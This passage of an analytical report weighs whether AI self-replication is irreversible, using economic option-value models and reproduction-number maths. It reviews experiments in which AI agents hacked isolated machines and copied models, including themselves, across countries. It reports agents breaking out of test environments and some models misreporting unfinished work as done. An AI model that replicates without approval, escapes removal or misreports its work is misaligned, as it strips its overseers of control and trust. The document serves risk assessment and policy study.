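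Economists have disagreed about which of them is stronger for the climate. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming fails both of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle the question. Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more about the damage. Ha-Duong's estimate favours earlier cuts, though an option value of about half the opportunity cost would not have justified them by itself. Since economists studying the same physical problem reached such different answers, we can't assume that the irreversibility of harm is always the stronger consideration.

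These climate estimates don't carry over to AI, so estimating the loss from forgoing uncontrolled replication requires looking at what people would give up. A country that cuts emissions early replaces power stations that would have run for decades. A developer that forgoes unapproved copying keeps staff on call to approve copies, builds software for requesting approval, and isolates the machines it uses to test its models. If replication turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop the approval step at once, and much of the remaining equipment would still be useful against thieves and ordinary malware, so little of the spending is sunk in Kolstad's sense.

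The developer does lose the benefit of unapproved copying during the delay, which is b in the worked example. Here b should include only the benefit that approved copying can't supply. The loss is limited to cases where no human is available in time, such as when a system could have kept a hospital's records running by moving to another machine during a network failure. Even then, an operator could often approve the backup machines in advance. The Beijing signatories, who asked for human assistance as well as approval, might not accept that arrangement, but a looser rule could allow it. If advance approval secured 15 of the 20 units of benefit in the example, b would be only 5.

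Caution could still do harm. The damage from a breakdown during the delay would be irreversible too, and any deaths it caused would count against waiting. Waiting would also achieve less if other actors went ahead, a problem discussed in "Can irreversibility justify an absolute ban?" Early climate policy requires investments that can't be undone, which is a reason to delay it. But that reason is weak here, provided the rule covers only copying that no human has approved.

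### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The most serious doubt is about where the knowledge would come from. Two models of AI adoption lead to conflicting recommendations because they are built on different assumptions about its source.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that raises growth but could bring a disaster, in which it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but each year without it makes it less likely, so society learns just by waiting. If it does happen, each sector already using the technology may be unable to switch back. They showed that adoption should then be gradual, starting in sectors with little potential for damage and speeding up once society is fairly confident that no disaster is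 coming.

They illustrated this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an expected 20 years before it strikes, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector could not switch back. Full adoption took about 40 years for a technology that raised annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years for one that raised it by 1.8 points. By their formula, the chance of disaster falls to about 3% after 40 years without one and to about 1% after 60. Adoption takes longer for the faster-growing technology because they assumed that damage rises with capability, and because a short delay matters less when future gains are growing quickly.

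The model's planner is risk-neutral, so irreversibility explains the slow pace of adoption. If every sector could switch back, the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected to the assumption that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. He called this "lab learning" and compared it with learning by doing. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so a society can't discover harms without adopting it. The table shows how adoption in the first of two periods compares with what a planner who expects to learn nothing would choose. An optimistic planner would adopt AI based on today's estimates, and a pessimistic one would not.

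| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: faster, if learning could change the later decision |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: no change |

If people can learn about a technology only by using it, and can reverse its adoption, even a moderately pessimistic planner should adopt it fully at once, accept an expected loss in the first period, and withdraw if harm appears. Irreversibility weakens the case for adoption, but the planner may still do best to adopt the technology to a limited extent in order to learn about it.

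The worked example shows how this would look. Suppose the regulator permits a share x of replication now, nobody can recall that share, and the chance of discovering harm is also x. If replication is harmful and the regulator finds out, the public loses only on the share already permitted. If the regulator doesn't find out, the rest follows and the public loses everything. The expected value is

20x + 90 − 50(1 − x + x²) = 40 + 70x − 50x².

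This value is greatest at x = 0.7, where it is 64.5, compared with 60 for permitting everything and 40 for waiting without learning. A regulator in that situation should neither ban replication nor allow it freely.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also considers learning by doing, in an economy with two competing technologies whose harms are both uncertain. He concludes that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology beforehand, because firms then take the possible harm into account while society keeps learning from use.

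In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose scale can only go up and about which people learn in both ways. Some side effects appear only once the technology has spread and enough time has passed. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much of the harm to the public the firm ignores.

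Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This experience is the best evidence in this literature for learning by doing. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments the following month.

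### Which assumptions fit replication

Acemoglu and Lensman's treatment of reversal fits self-replication better than Gans's. They gave each sector a probability of being stuck with the technology, while Gans treated complete reversibility and complete irreversibility as separate cases. A probability suits self-replication because defenders may or may not be able to remove a population of copies. Gans's strongest argument for fast adoption assumes that people can reverse it. His argument for liability makes a similar assumption, that firms can switch freely between the two technologies in each period. But once a company has let copies escape, neither changing supplier nor paying court-ordered damages removes them.

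Partial adoption also fits badly. The pilot is worth 64.5 only if the other 30% of replication stays unreleased until the regulator has the results. If the permitted copies can make the rest, a harmful pilot causes the full loss of 500 whatever its size. Its expected value is then only 40 + 20x, which rises steadily to the 60 of full permission, so a small trial no longer has an advantage. A speed limit has the same problem. Developers can obey a cap on approved copies, and a regulator can raise it step by step, but developers can't slow down copies they no longer control. The cap therefore has to stay at zero until the regulator is ready to accept the consequences of release.

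The case on learning is more mixed. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed for simplicity that adoption does not affect how fast people learn, but they acknowledged that early adoption might in practice speed up learning or add to the risk. Finding out whether copies would do harm requires experiments, so a moratorium without a research programme would give up b and gain nothing in return. Gans similarly recommends policies to ensure that learning happens during a delay, and suggests making laboratory tests more precise because they may be the cheapest way to learn.

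Replication is easier to test this way than many uses of AI. Researchers can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it replicates. They have already done so, and the results appear in "In what sense could AI self-replication be irreversible?" They can also measure how quickly copies appear and practise finding and deleting them. This is learning by doing on a small scale, but it doesn't require releasing the model, so researchers avoid the choice between learning and safety on which Gans's result depends.

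*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes the same distinction. A company that runs a limited pilot can still choose to deploy later and, unlike one that merely waits, learns something about its own organisation. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research on business options that a staged decision counts as an option only if the possible loss is bounded. An isolated network bounds the loss from a replication test as long as the isolation holds, but the July breakout shows that it may not.

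Gans points out that contained tests work when the process in the laboratory is the same as the one outside, as with many drugs and building materials. They reveal direct effects but miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response. Laboratory work can therefore largely establish whether a model can copy itself, which is a direct effect. It can establish much less about how much harm a large population of copies would do over several months, because that depends on how criminals, security companies and the owners of the machines react. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

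Replication belongs mainly in the lower right cell of the table, where adoption is irreversible and people can learn in the laboratory, though imperfectly. In that cell, an optimist should wait and a pessimist should do what they would have done anyway. The regulator in the worked example is an optimist because they would permit replication on today's estimates.

### How good a test has to be

Suppose that a contained test detects the harm with probability q if replication is harmful, and never raises a false alarm if it is harmless. Gans uses the same assumption for laboratory learning. A regulator who waits for the result refuses permission if the test finds harm and otherwise permits replication in the second period. The public then gains G if replication is harmless and loses L only if it is harmful and the test missed it. Waiting is worth

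(1 − p)G − p(1 − q)L = 90 − 50(1 − q) = 40 + 50q.

Permission now is still worth 60, so the regulator should wait if q is above 0.4. In general, when permission now has a positive expected value, waiting wins if

qpL > b.

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the right side is the benefit given up while the test runs. The later gain G drops out, as it did with a perfect test.

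| Chance of detecting harm, q | Value of waiting | Chance of harm after a clean test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10% | Permit now |
| 0.2 | 50 | 8.2% | Permit now |
| 0.4 | 60 | 6.3% | Equal |
| 0.6 | 70 | 4.3% | Wait |
| 0.8 | 80 | 2.2% | Wait |
| 1 | 90 | 0% | Wait |

A test can therefore be worth waiting for even if it misses more than half of all harms. The detection rate it needs depends on b. If advance approval reduced b to 5, as suggested above, the test would need to detect only one harm in ten. Someone who thinks a small open pilot is possible should use a higher standard, because waiting then has to beat 64.5, which requires q to be at least 0.49.

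Defects in the test raise the threshold for q. If the test wrongly flagged one harmless system in ten as dangerous, and the regulator always followed the result, the public would lose 9 units of expected gain and q would have to exceed 0.58. The test may also release the system it is supposed to contain. With a 2% chance of that, the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and q has to exceed 0.42. These corrections are small with the invented numbers, but the expected loss from a release grows in proportion to L.

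Waiting also stops being worthwhile eventually. Suppose a test with q = 0.6 comes back clean, which lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 4.3%. The regulator could postpone again, giving up another 20 for a second, independent test of the same quality. That test would prevent an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.043 × 500, or about 13, which is less than the 20 given up. The regulator should now permit replication, although nobody has shown it to be safe. A new and more capable model would need a new calculation, with its own p and L.

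A larger loss makes waiting easier to justify but harder to end. If L were 5,000 instead of 500, permission now would be worth 20 + 90 − 500 = −390, and the regulator would refuse it even if waiting would teach it nothing. Tests would then matter because only a clean result could lead the regulator to grant permission later. Even a clean result would justify permission only if the expected gain of 90 exceeded the expected loss from harms the test missed, 500(1 − q), which means the test would have to detect more than 82% of harms.

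## In what sense could AI self-replication be irreversible?

The worked example has so far assumed that nobody can remove the copies once replication has started. Whether that is true depends on what "irreversible" means and on facts about software and networks that researchers have only begun to gather.

### Three meanings of the word

Taken literally, every event is irreversible. As Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time runs one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. A special rule for irreversible harms therefore needs a narrower definition. The philosopher Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asked whether each only describes the world or also evaluates it. For self-replication, it helps to distinguish three claims: that removing the copies is physically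 impossible, that it would cost too much, and that nothing could make up for the damage they do.

Reversing AI self-replication is physically possible. Anyone who controls a machine can delete the copy on it, and in principle people could delete every copy this way. By contrast, no amount of effort brings back an extinct species.

It is more plausible that removing every copy would take too much effort or do too much damage to be worthwhile. People have to find a copy before they can delete it, and the copies may be on machines in many countries, whose owners don't know about them or don't care. It is also hard to know whether every copy has been found, and a single missed one may be enough to start the spread again. Governments could in principle switch off every computer that might hold a copy, but that would do more damage than most of the harms they were trying to prevent. Irreversibility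 in this sense comes in degrees and is partly a judgement about how much effort removal is worth, but it is enough for the economists' argument.

The third claim is about value. Sunstein separates two ideas that environmentalists may mean by "irreversible" harm. The first comes from economics, underlies quasi-option value, and supports spending more on precautions. The second comes from environmental ethics and concerns goods, such as a species, whose loss differs in kind from a loss of money. Sunstein calls these goods incommensurable, but adds that this doesn't make them infinitely valuable. The ethical idea supports a certain way of thinking about the loss, but no particular policy.

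Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if whatever people can do is not enough. A population of AI copies isn't itself such a loss, but its effects could be. If a patient died while copies were disrupting a hospital's network, the hospital could delete every copy and pay compensation, but neither would bring the patient back.

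Irreparable damage and difficulty of removal can occur separately. A copy that defenders delete within an hour might already have done irreparable damage, while a population of copies that nobody can delete might do little more than send spam. In the worked example, irreparable damage makes the loss L larger, while difficulty of removal prevents the regulator from avoiding L after learning the truth.

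How much self-replication changes irreversibly also depends on who already has the weights. If a company has kept them secret, an escaped copy gives outsiders a chance to save them, and deleting that copy afterwards does not make the weights secret again. If the developer published the weights, anyone can download them and start the model again, even if every self-replicated copy is deleted. Publishing them was itself an irreversible step, which a ban on self-replication would not undo. Such a ban could still prevent copies from running on machines whose owners never agreed to host them.

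### Why copying differs from a single release

AI copies can replace the ones that defenders delete, so the number initially released is a poor guide to the number later. This differs from a tank leaking a fixed amount of a chemical, where cleaning up 99% of it removes most of the problem.

Mathematicians model this kind of growth as a branching process, which they also use for epidemics. Each copy makes a random number of new copies before someone removes it, and each new copy does the same. The average number of new copies per copy is the reproduction number, R. If R is 0.8, a thousand copies lead on average to 800 in the next generation, then 640, and the line eventually dies out. If R is 1.2, a thousand copies lead on average to 1,200, then 1,440.

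Growth on average doesn't guarantee that a particular line survives, because the original copy may be removed before it makes any others. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate, then with R = 1.2 a copy has a 30% chance of making none before its removal.

Let s be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. If that copy makes k new ones, the line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability sᵏ. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives

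s = e^(−R(1 − s)).

The value s = 1 always satisfies this equation. If R is at most 1, it is the only solution between 0 and 1, so the line is certain to die out. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the probability that the line dies out. If ten copies start separate lines, the probability that all ten die out is s¹⁰.

| R | Chance of dying out, from one copy | Chance of dying out, from ten copies |
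|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 91% | 37% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | Less than 0.0001% |

When R is only slightly above 1, then, whether the AI persists depends heavily on how many copies escape. At R = 1.2, a single copy's line will probably die out, but if ten copies escape, at least one line will almost certainly survive. At R = 2, even a single copy has an 80% chance of starting a line that persists.

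These percentages depend on the Poisson assumption. Suppose instead that each copy keeps reproducing until defenders find it, and that they are equally likely to find it on any given day. Some copies then last much longer than others and make most of the new ones. The chance that a single line dies out becomes 1/R, which is 83% at R = 1.2, and the chance that all ten lines die out is 16% instead of 2%. The threshold is R = 1 in both versions. Both also treat R as constant, although in practice it would fall as vulnerable machines ran out and defenders learned to recognise the copies.

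A line of copies that is certain to die out can still do damage before it does. If each copy makes R new copies on average, and R is below 1, each original leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, counting itself. That is 5 copies at R = 0.8 and 100 at R = 0.99.

### R depends on the defenders too

R equals the rate at which a copy makes new ones multiplied by the time it lasts before someone removes it, so it depends on defenders as well as on the AI model. If each copy sets up one new copy every five days (an invented figure) and lasts ten days on average, R is 2. If defenders cut that average to four days, R falls to 0.8 and the copies die out, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

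The example also shows why a large clean-up can fail. If copies last ten days and are removed at random, the population doubles about every seven days. If defenders delete 99% of the copies at once and then return to their earlier rate of removal, the population recovers within about seven weeks. If they find copies within four days and keep doing so, the population halves every two weeks without any large operation, though it would still take about six months to fall from 10,000 copies to one.

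To determine whether replication is irreversible, researchers have to find out both how fast copies appear and how long they last. Nearly all the experiments so far measure how fast copies appear, which doesn't establish that they would be impossible to remove.

### From single steps to whole chains

In 2025, few models could do everything that replication requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published that year, divided the ability into four parts: getting the model's weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping the machines without coming back under human control. The institute tested seven frontier models on 20 kinds of task in a contained environment. On 15 of them, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and on 9 of them this was also true of the hardest versions.

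The models did badly at passing identity checks, getting weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running. The last weakness is the closest RepliBench comes to evidence about how easily copies could be removed, and it suggests that copies made by the models of 2025 would not have lasted long. The institute warned that the consequences of replication might be "especially difficult to reverse", but it didn't measure how difficult. It also noted that a model which fails a necessary step probably can't replicate, but one that passes every step separately might still fail to combine them. Some models refused a task after identifying the environment as simulated, or reported finishing work they had never started. Behaviour like this lowers q, the chance that a test detects the harm.

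A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American organisation, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told AI agents to break into a second machine on an isolated network and set up a working model there, along with the software that lets it act. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. The target had one planted flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add.

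| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

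The 81% figure attracted the most attention, but it isn't strictly a rate of self-replication, because Claude Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights. It installed a model from Qwen, a Chinese family with public weights. The result shows that a strong model can do the work and how fast models improved in nine months. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but succeeded in at most a third of the runs in which they agreed to try. Some models often refused, including GPT-5.4, which declined in 46 of 82 runs.

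Air and colleagues also showed that copies can make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes and involved no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, which was easy because they had set up all four machines and knew where every copy was.

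The reproduction number, R, is the success rate multiplied by the average number of attempts each copy makes. A copy that makes one attempt, with a 33% chance of success, has an R of 0.33, and its line soon dies out. For R to exceed 1, each copy would have to try more than three such machines on average before someone removed it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first target to 9% and 6% on later ones. At those later rates, each copy would need about 11 and 16 attempts, respectively, for R to reach 1.

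The main uncertainty is whether copies could make that many attempts. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues compare this with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. If suitable machines were plentiful, a copy could make hundreds of attempts in that time, and R would be far above 1. But the agents already had the target's address. Outside the laboratory they would have to find machines that are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough to run the model. The researchers think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's public simulator shows what would happen if agents spread as effectively on the internet as they did in the laboratory. That assumption is doubtful because the laboratory targets were so weak.

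The ten-day figure may also overstate the copies' ability to spread. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would need. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, likewise expects that covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues agree that replication leaves visible signs, but say these may not stand out because AI companies move large models every day.

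Watkins was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model escaping by itself. Who starts the copying affects how likely it is to happen, since the Palisade agents copied models because researchers told them to. It matters less for reversibility, because defenders have to search for copies in much the same way whether a criminal or an AI system launched the first one.

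### Small models on household devices

The experts' doubts about size apply to models that need a data centre or at least a powerful server. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, considers models small enough to run on cheap household electronics. It concludes that such models might be only months away from being able to spread across devices like smart ovens and television boxes. The population would grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

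A population has a doubling time only if R is above 1, meaning that new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. The forecast therefore depends on weak defences. This condition is plausible for household devices, because many have poor security and nobody monitors them the way a company monitors its network.

Anthropic's researchers tested separately whether a model could run on such devices and whether it could spread between them. For the first test, they connected 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly an hour for a page or two of text (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). To copy itself, a model that needs 15 boxes has to take over 15 more. Smaller models can run on less hardware, and one with 9 billion parameters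 got a model running on eight of nine types of device.

To test spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and infected one with an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that only one of the open-weight models they tested completed every step. This was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers have shown that a small model can run on household hardware and that a larger model can spread across simulated devices, but they have not shown one model doing both.

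The conditions were also easy, because the researchers left the simulated devices without a login. According to Saxton, they describe the results as an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the worm, that the researchers told it to spread, and that they had left the machines open. He argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still fell short of what the headline claimed.

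A criminal would also launch the worm and tell it to spread, so Kurtzer's objections to those parts of the design carry less weight for deliberate misuse than for an AI system acting on its own. The missing login is a more serious problem, because logins are one of the main obstacles that keep R down. The four successes in five trials were on machines without a login, so they don't show how often a copy would succeed on machines that require one.

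### Can the copies adapt?

The copies would be harder to remove if they got better at spreading over time, as pathogens do. Hintze argues that a model that only copies its weights file can't evolve, because every copy is exact and natural selection has no variation to work on. This should help defenders, who would be looking for the same file everywhere, although many legitimate users of a public model have that file too.

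Exact copies can nevertheless pass on what they learn. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies, and their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Their instructions improved, while their weights stayed the same. If a population did this outside the laboratory, its R could rise, at least until it ran short of machines.

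Self-replicating AI can also spread despite frequent failures if it keeps trying. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated virtual network of varied machines. Individual attempts to break in often failed, but the worm had no single point of failure, and active copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. R depends on the number of successes during a copy's lifetime, so a low success rate protects a network only if defenders remove copies quickly.

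### Has Anthropic's projection come true?

Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by the end of 2026, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. As of early December, nobody appears to have reported a small model matching GLM-5.2 on these tests, but a few weeks of the year remain, and a laboratory might not publish such a result immediately.

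In Hintze's November experiments, models had to write a program that trains a new, very small language model, which then reproduces the same program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. The task doesn't involve searching for machines or copying an existing model's weights, so these results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's projection.

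If a small model does match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year, that would show it can carry out all the steps on devices without a login, and would be a reason to expect copies to appear faster. How long the copies last would still depend on the people who make the devices, run the networks and own the television boxes.

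## What follows if the copies can be partly recalled?

Defenders trying to remove a population of AI copies might remove all of them, most of them, or all of them at ruinous expense. The worked example has so far assumed that no copies can be recalled. Without that assumption, reversibility is a matter of degree, and the strength of the case for waiting depends on how many copies can be recalled and at what expense.

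According to MichaelA's (2023) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an effect may fade once people stop sustaining it, or people may work to undo it. MichaelA expects fading to matter more in most cases. AI copies fade only if their reproduction number, R, is below 1. If R is above 1, the population grows until somebody acts, so reversal depends on the recall.

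### Selling the factory back

Economists have mostly studied partial reversal by looking at firms that can resell a machine for less than they paid. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) starts with a firm that can't resell. For $800, it can build a factory that makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building now has an expected net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net present value of $386, so the firm should wait.

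Now suppose the firm could sell the factory next year. If the price has fallen, the factory is still worth $550 to its owner, so an offer below that changes nothing. Each dollar offered above $550 makes building today worth about 45 cents more, but building today becomes the better choice only once the offer passes $740. The firm should therefore wait unless it expects to get back more than nine-tenths of its money.

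*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) gives the general theory. A firm that can resell its equipment holds a put option, a right to sell at a set price, which makes it more willing to invest. The chance to invest later is a call option, a right to buy, and the firm is less willing to invest now because doing so gives up that option. Irreversibility removes the put option, but the reason to hesitate comes from the call option. A firm that could neither resell its equipment nor invest later could correctly use the conventional test.

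They also found that a guaranteed exit makes the worst outcomes irrelevant to the decision. If a firm will sell whenever its equipment is worth less than the resale price, it doesn't matter how much less. Without an exit, the firm has to consider every detail of the bad outcomes.

However, the firm may be unable to exit just when it needs to. Abel and colleagues give the example of a steelmaker, which wants to sell its plant when demand for steel is weak and no other steelmaker wants to buy one. Office furniture holds its value better because firms in other industries can use it. AI copies may be more like the steel plant. Copies that do serious damage are likely to be the ones that hide and spread well, so defenders who can easily clear harmless copies may fail to clear harmful ones. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of recall when replication has proved harmful.

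### The worked example with a chance of recall

In the worked example, with its invented numbers, let r be that chance. (In Dasgupta's forest formula, r was a discount rate.) Let C = 50 be the cost of a successful recall, including the search, the disruption to the owners of the machines and any damage the copies do first. If the recall fails, the public loses L = 500 as before. A regulator who permits replication now and then learns that it is harmful can expect to lose (1 − r)L + rC, so permission now is worth

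b + (1 − p)G − p[(1 − r)L + rC].

Waiting for the truth is still worth (1 − p)G, so the regulator should permit replication now only if

b > p[(1 − r)L + rC].

This reduces to the earlier condition, b > pL, if recall is impossible, and to b > pC if recall is certain. L no longer matters in the second case, as in Abel and colleagues' result about a guaranteed exit. With b = 20 and p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 50 − 45r, so the condition holds only when r is above 2/3.

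| Chance of recall, r | Value of permission now, L = 500 | Value of permission now, L = 5,000 | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −390 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 82.5 | −142.5 | 90 |
| 0.67 | 90 | −60 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 100.5 | 55.5 | 90 |
| 0.97 | 103.7 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 90 |

Partial recall therefore weakens the case for waiting gradually. Each percentage point added to r lowers the benefit that would justify permission by 0.45, and the only threshold is the point where the values of permitting and waiting cross. A large enough loss restores the case for waiting. With L = 5,000, permission becomes the better choice only when r reaches 0.97.

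The largest chance of failure that the regulator should accept is

1 − r = (b/p − C)/(L − C),

which is 150/(L − C) with these numbers. It is a third when L is 500, about 3% when L is 5,000 and 0.3% when L is 50,000. A tenfold increase in the loss requires recall to fail about a tenth as often.

If the loss from carrying out a recall, C, were more than 200, permission would be the wrong choice even if recall never failed. The same problem arises if b is small. If advance approval reduced b to 5, even certain recall with a C of 50 would only make permission as good as waiting. The possibility of recall therefore supports permission only where unapproved copying achieves something that approved copying can't.

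The threshold also depends on how people learn. If the regulator relies on a contained test with a detection rate of q, the condition becomes b > qp[(1 − r)L + rC]. With q = 0.6, permission is better once r passes 0.37. Waiting is worth less because the test would miss two-fifths of the harm, but permission is no safer. If people could learn only by releasing copies, as in Gans's model of learning by doing, the best pilot in the earlier example was 70% of full permission. With recall, full permission becomes best once r reaches one-third, again assuming that a pilot stays at its original size.

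### When nobody knows whether recall would work

A regulator is unlikely to know r. Mäler's 2002 survey for the Beijer Institute, *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considers a planner who doesn't know whether a step can be undone. The best amount of development lies between what would be right if the step were certainly reversible and what would be right if it were certainly permanent, and it falls as the chance of permanence rises. If the choice is yes or no, a higher chance of permanence can turn permission into refusal, but never the reverse.

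Mäler calls this conclusion "intuitively obvious but very important". Even a planner who expects to learn nothing new should commit less if the step may be permanent and they may want less of the activity later for other reasons. A regulator therefore has reason to be cautious without proof that copies are beyond recall, even if a developer shows that recall might work.

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, suggest that small departures from full reversibility can matter much more than the worked example implies. They measure reversibility as the share of its outlay a firm recovers when it closes a project. In their numerical example, a firm that would recover everything should open the project when its product sells for 0.010 per unit, but a firm that would recover 98% should wait for 0.012, a fifth more. At 50% recovery, the opening price is almost the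 same as with no recovery, so most of the effect of irreversibility comes from the first small losses. They cite estimates that American manufacturers recover 87% and aerospace firms 28%, and regard complete reversibility as a fiction.

Davis and Cairns's firm can open and close many times as prices move, so if it reacted to every change, it would lose a little each time it opened and closed. The regulator in the worked example decides once and learns the truth once, so the expected loss falls linearly as r rises. A regulator who expected to permit and recall copies repeatedly as the evidence shifted back and forth would be more like the firm, and should be more reluctant to begin.

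Costly recall also complicates the irreversibility effect. When a step is all or nothing and permanent, the prospect of better information later never makes a decision maker more willing to take it now. This may not hold if the step can be reversed at a cost. Suppose recall always works and costs 50, and compare three regulators. One learns nothing before the second period. Another gets a crude test by then that flags every harmful system and a third of the harmless ones, so a flagged system has a 25% chance of being harmful, up from 10%. The last learns whether the system is harmful. The table shows how large the immediate benefit b has to be before permission now is better than waiting.

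| What the regulator will learn | b needed if recall is impossible | b needed if recall is certain and costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The result of the crude test | 20 | 20 |
| The truth | 50 | 5 |

The crude test gives a warning 40% of the time. After a warning, leaving the copies in place has an expected value of 75 − 125 = −50. Recalling them also has a value of −50, so recall doesn't help. A regulator who learns the truth needs recall only 10% of the time and then avoids a loss of 500. If b is 10, a regulator should wait if it expects to rely on the crude test, but permit replication at once if it expects to learn the truth.

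Mäler shows that when reversal costs a fixed amount per unit, some improvements in information increase the initial commitment and others reduce it. He adds that information increases small commitments and reduces large ones, and suggests that this may explain why economists disagree about early cuts in greenhouse gases. The claim about small and large commitments is less secure, because he derives it from how the slope of later value changes with the size of the commitment, whereas Epstein's condition concerns how the slope changes with beliefs. Mäler also finds that the irreversibility effect returns in full if the first steps of reversal cost almost nothing and the cost then rises smoothly. Recall of AI copies probably doesn't fit this case, because defenders may have to search a great many machines before they find the first copy.

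### Why deleting 99% of the copies may not be a recall

In practice, r depends on how long the copies have been spreading, what tools defenders have for finding them, and which jurisdictions let defenders delete software from other people's machines.

Suppose one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every three days. This figure is invented too, although Zhou and Freeman projected a doubling time of days. After 30 days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. Defenders then discover them and try to delete each one, with a 99% chance of success each time. On average, about ten copies survive. The chance that defenders delete every copy is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 29,000. Ten survivors would grow back to 1,024 in about 20 days.

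If they discover the copies after nine days, there are only eight, and the same method has a 92% chance of deleting them all.

| Discovery after | Copies | Chance of deleting all, at 99% each | Chance of deleting all, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 8 | 92% | 99% |
| 15 days | 32 | 72% | 97% |
| 21 days | 128 | 28% | 88% |
| 30 days | 1,024 | 0.003% | 36% |

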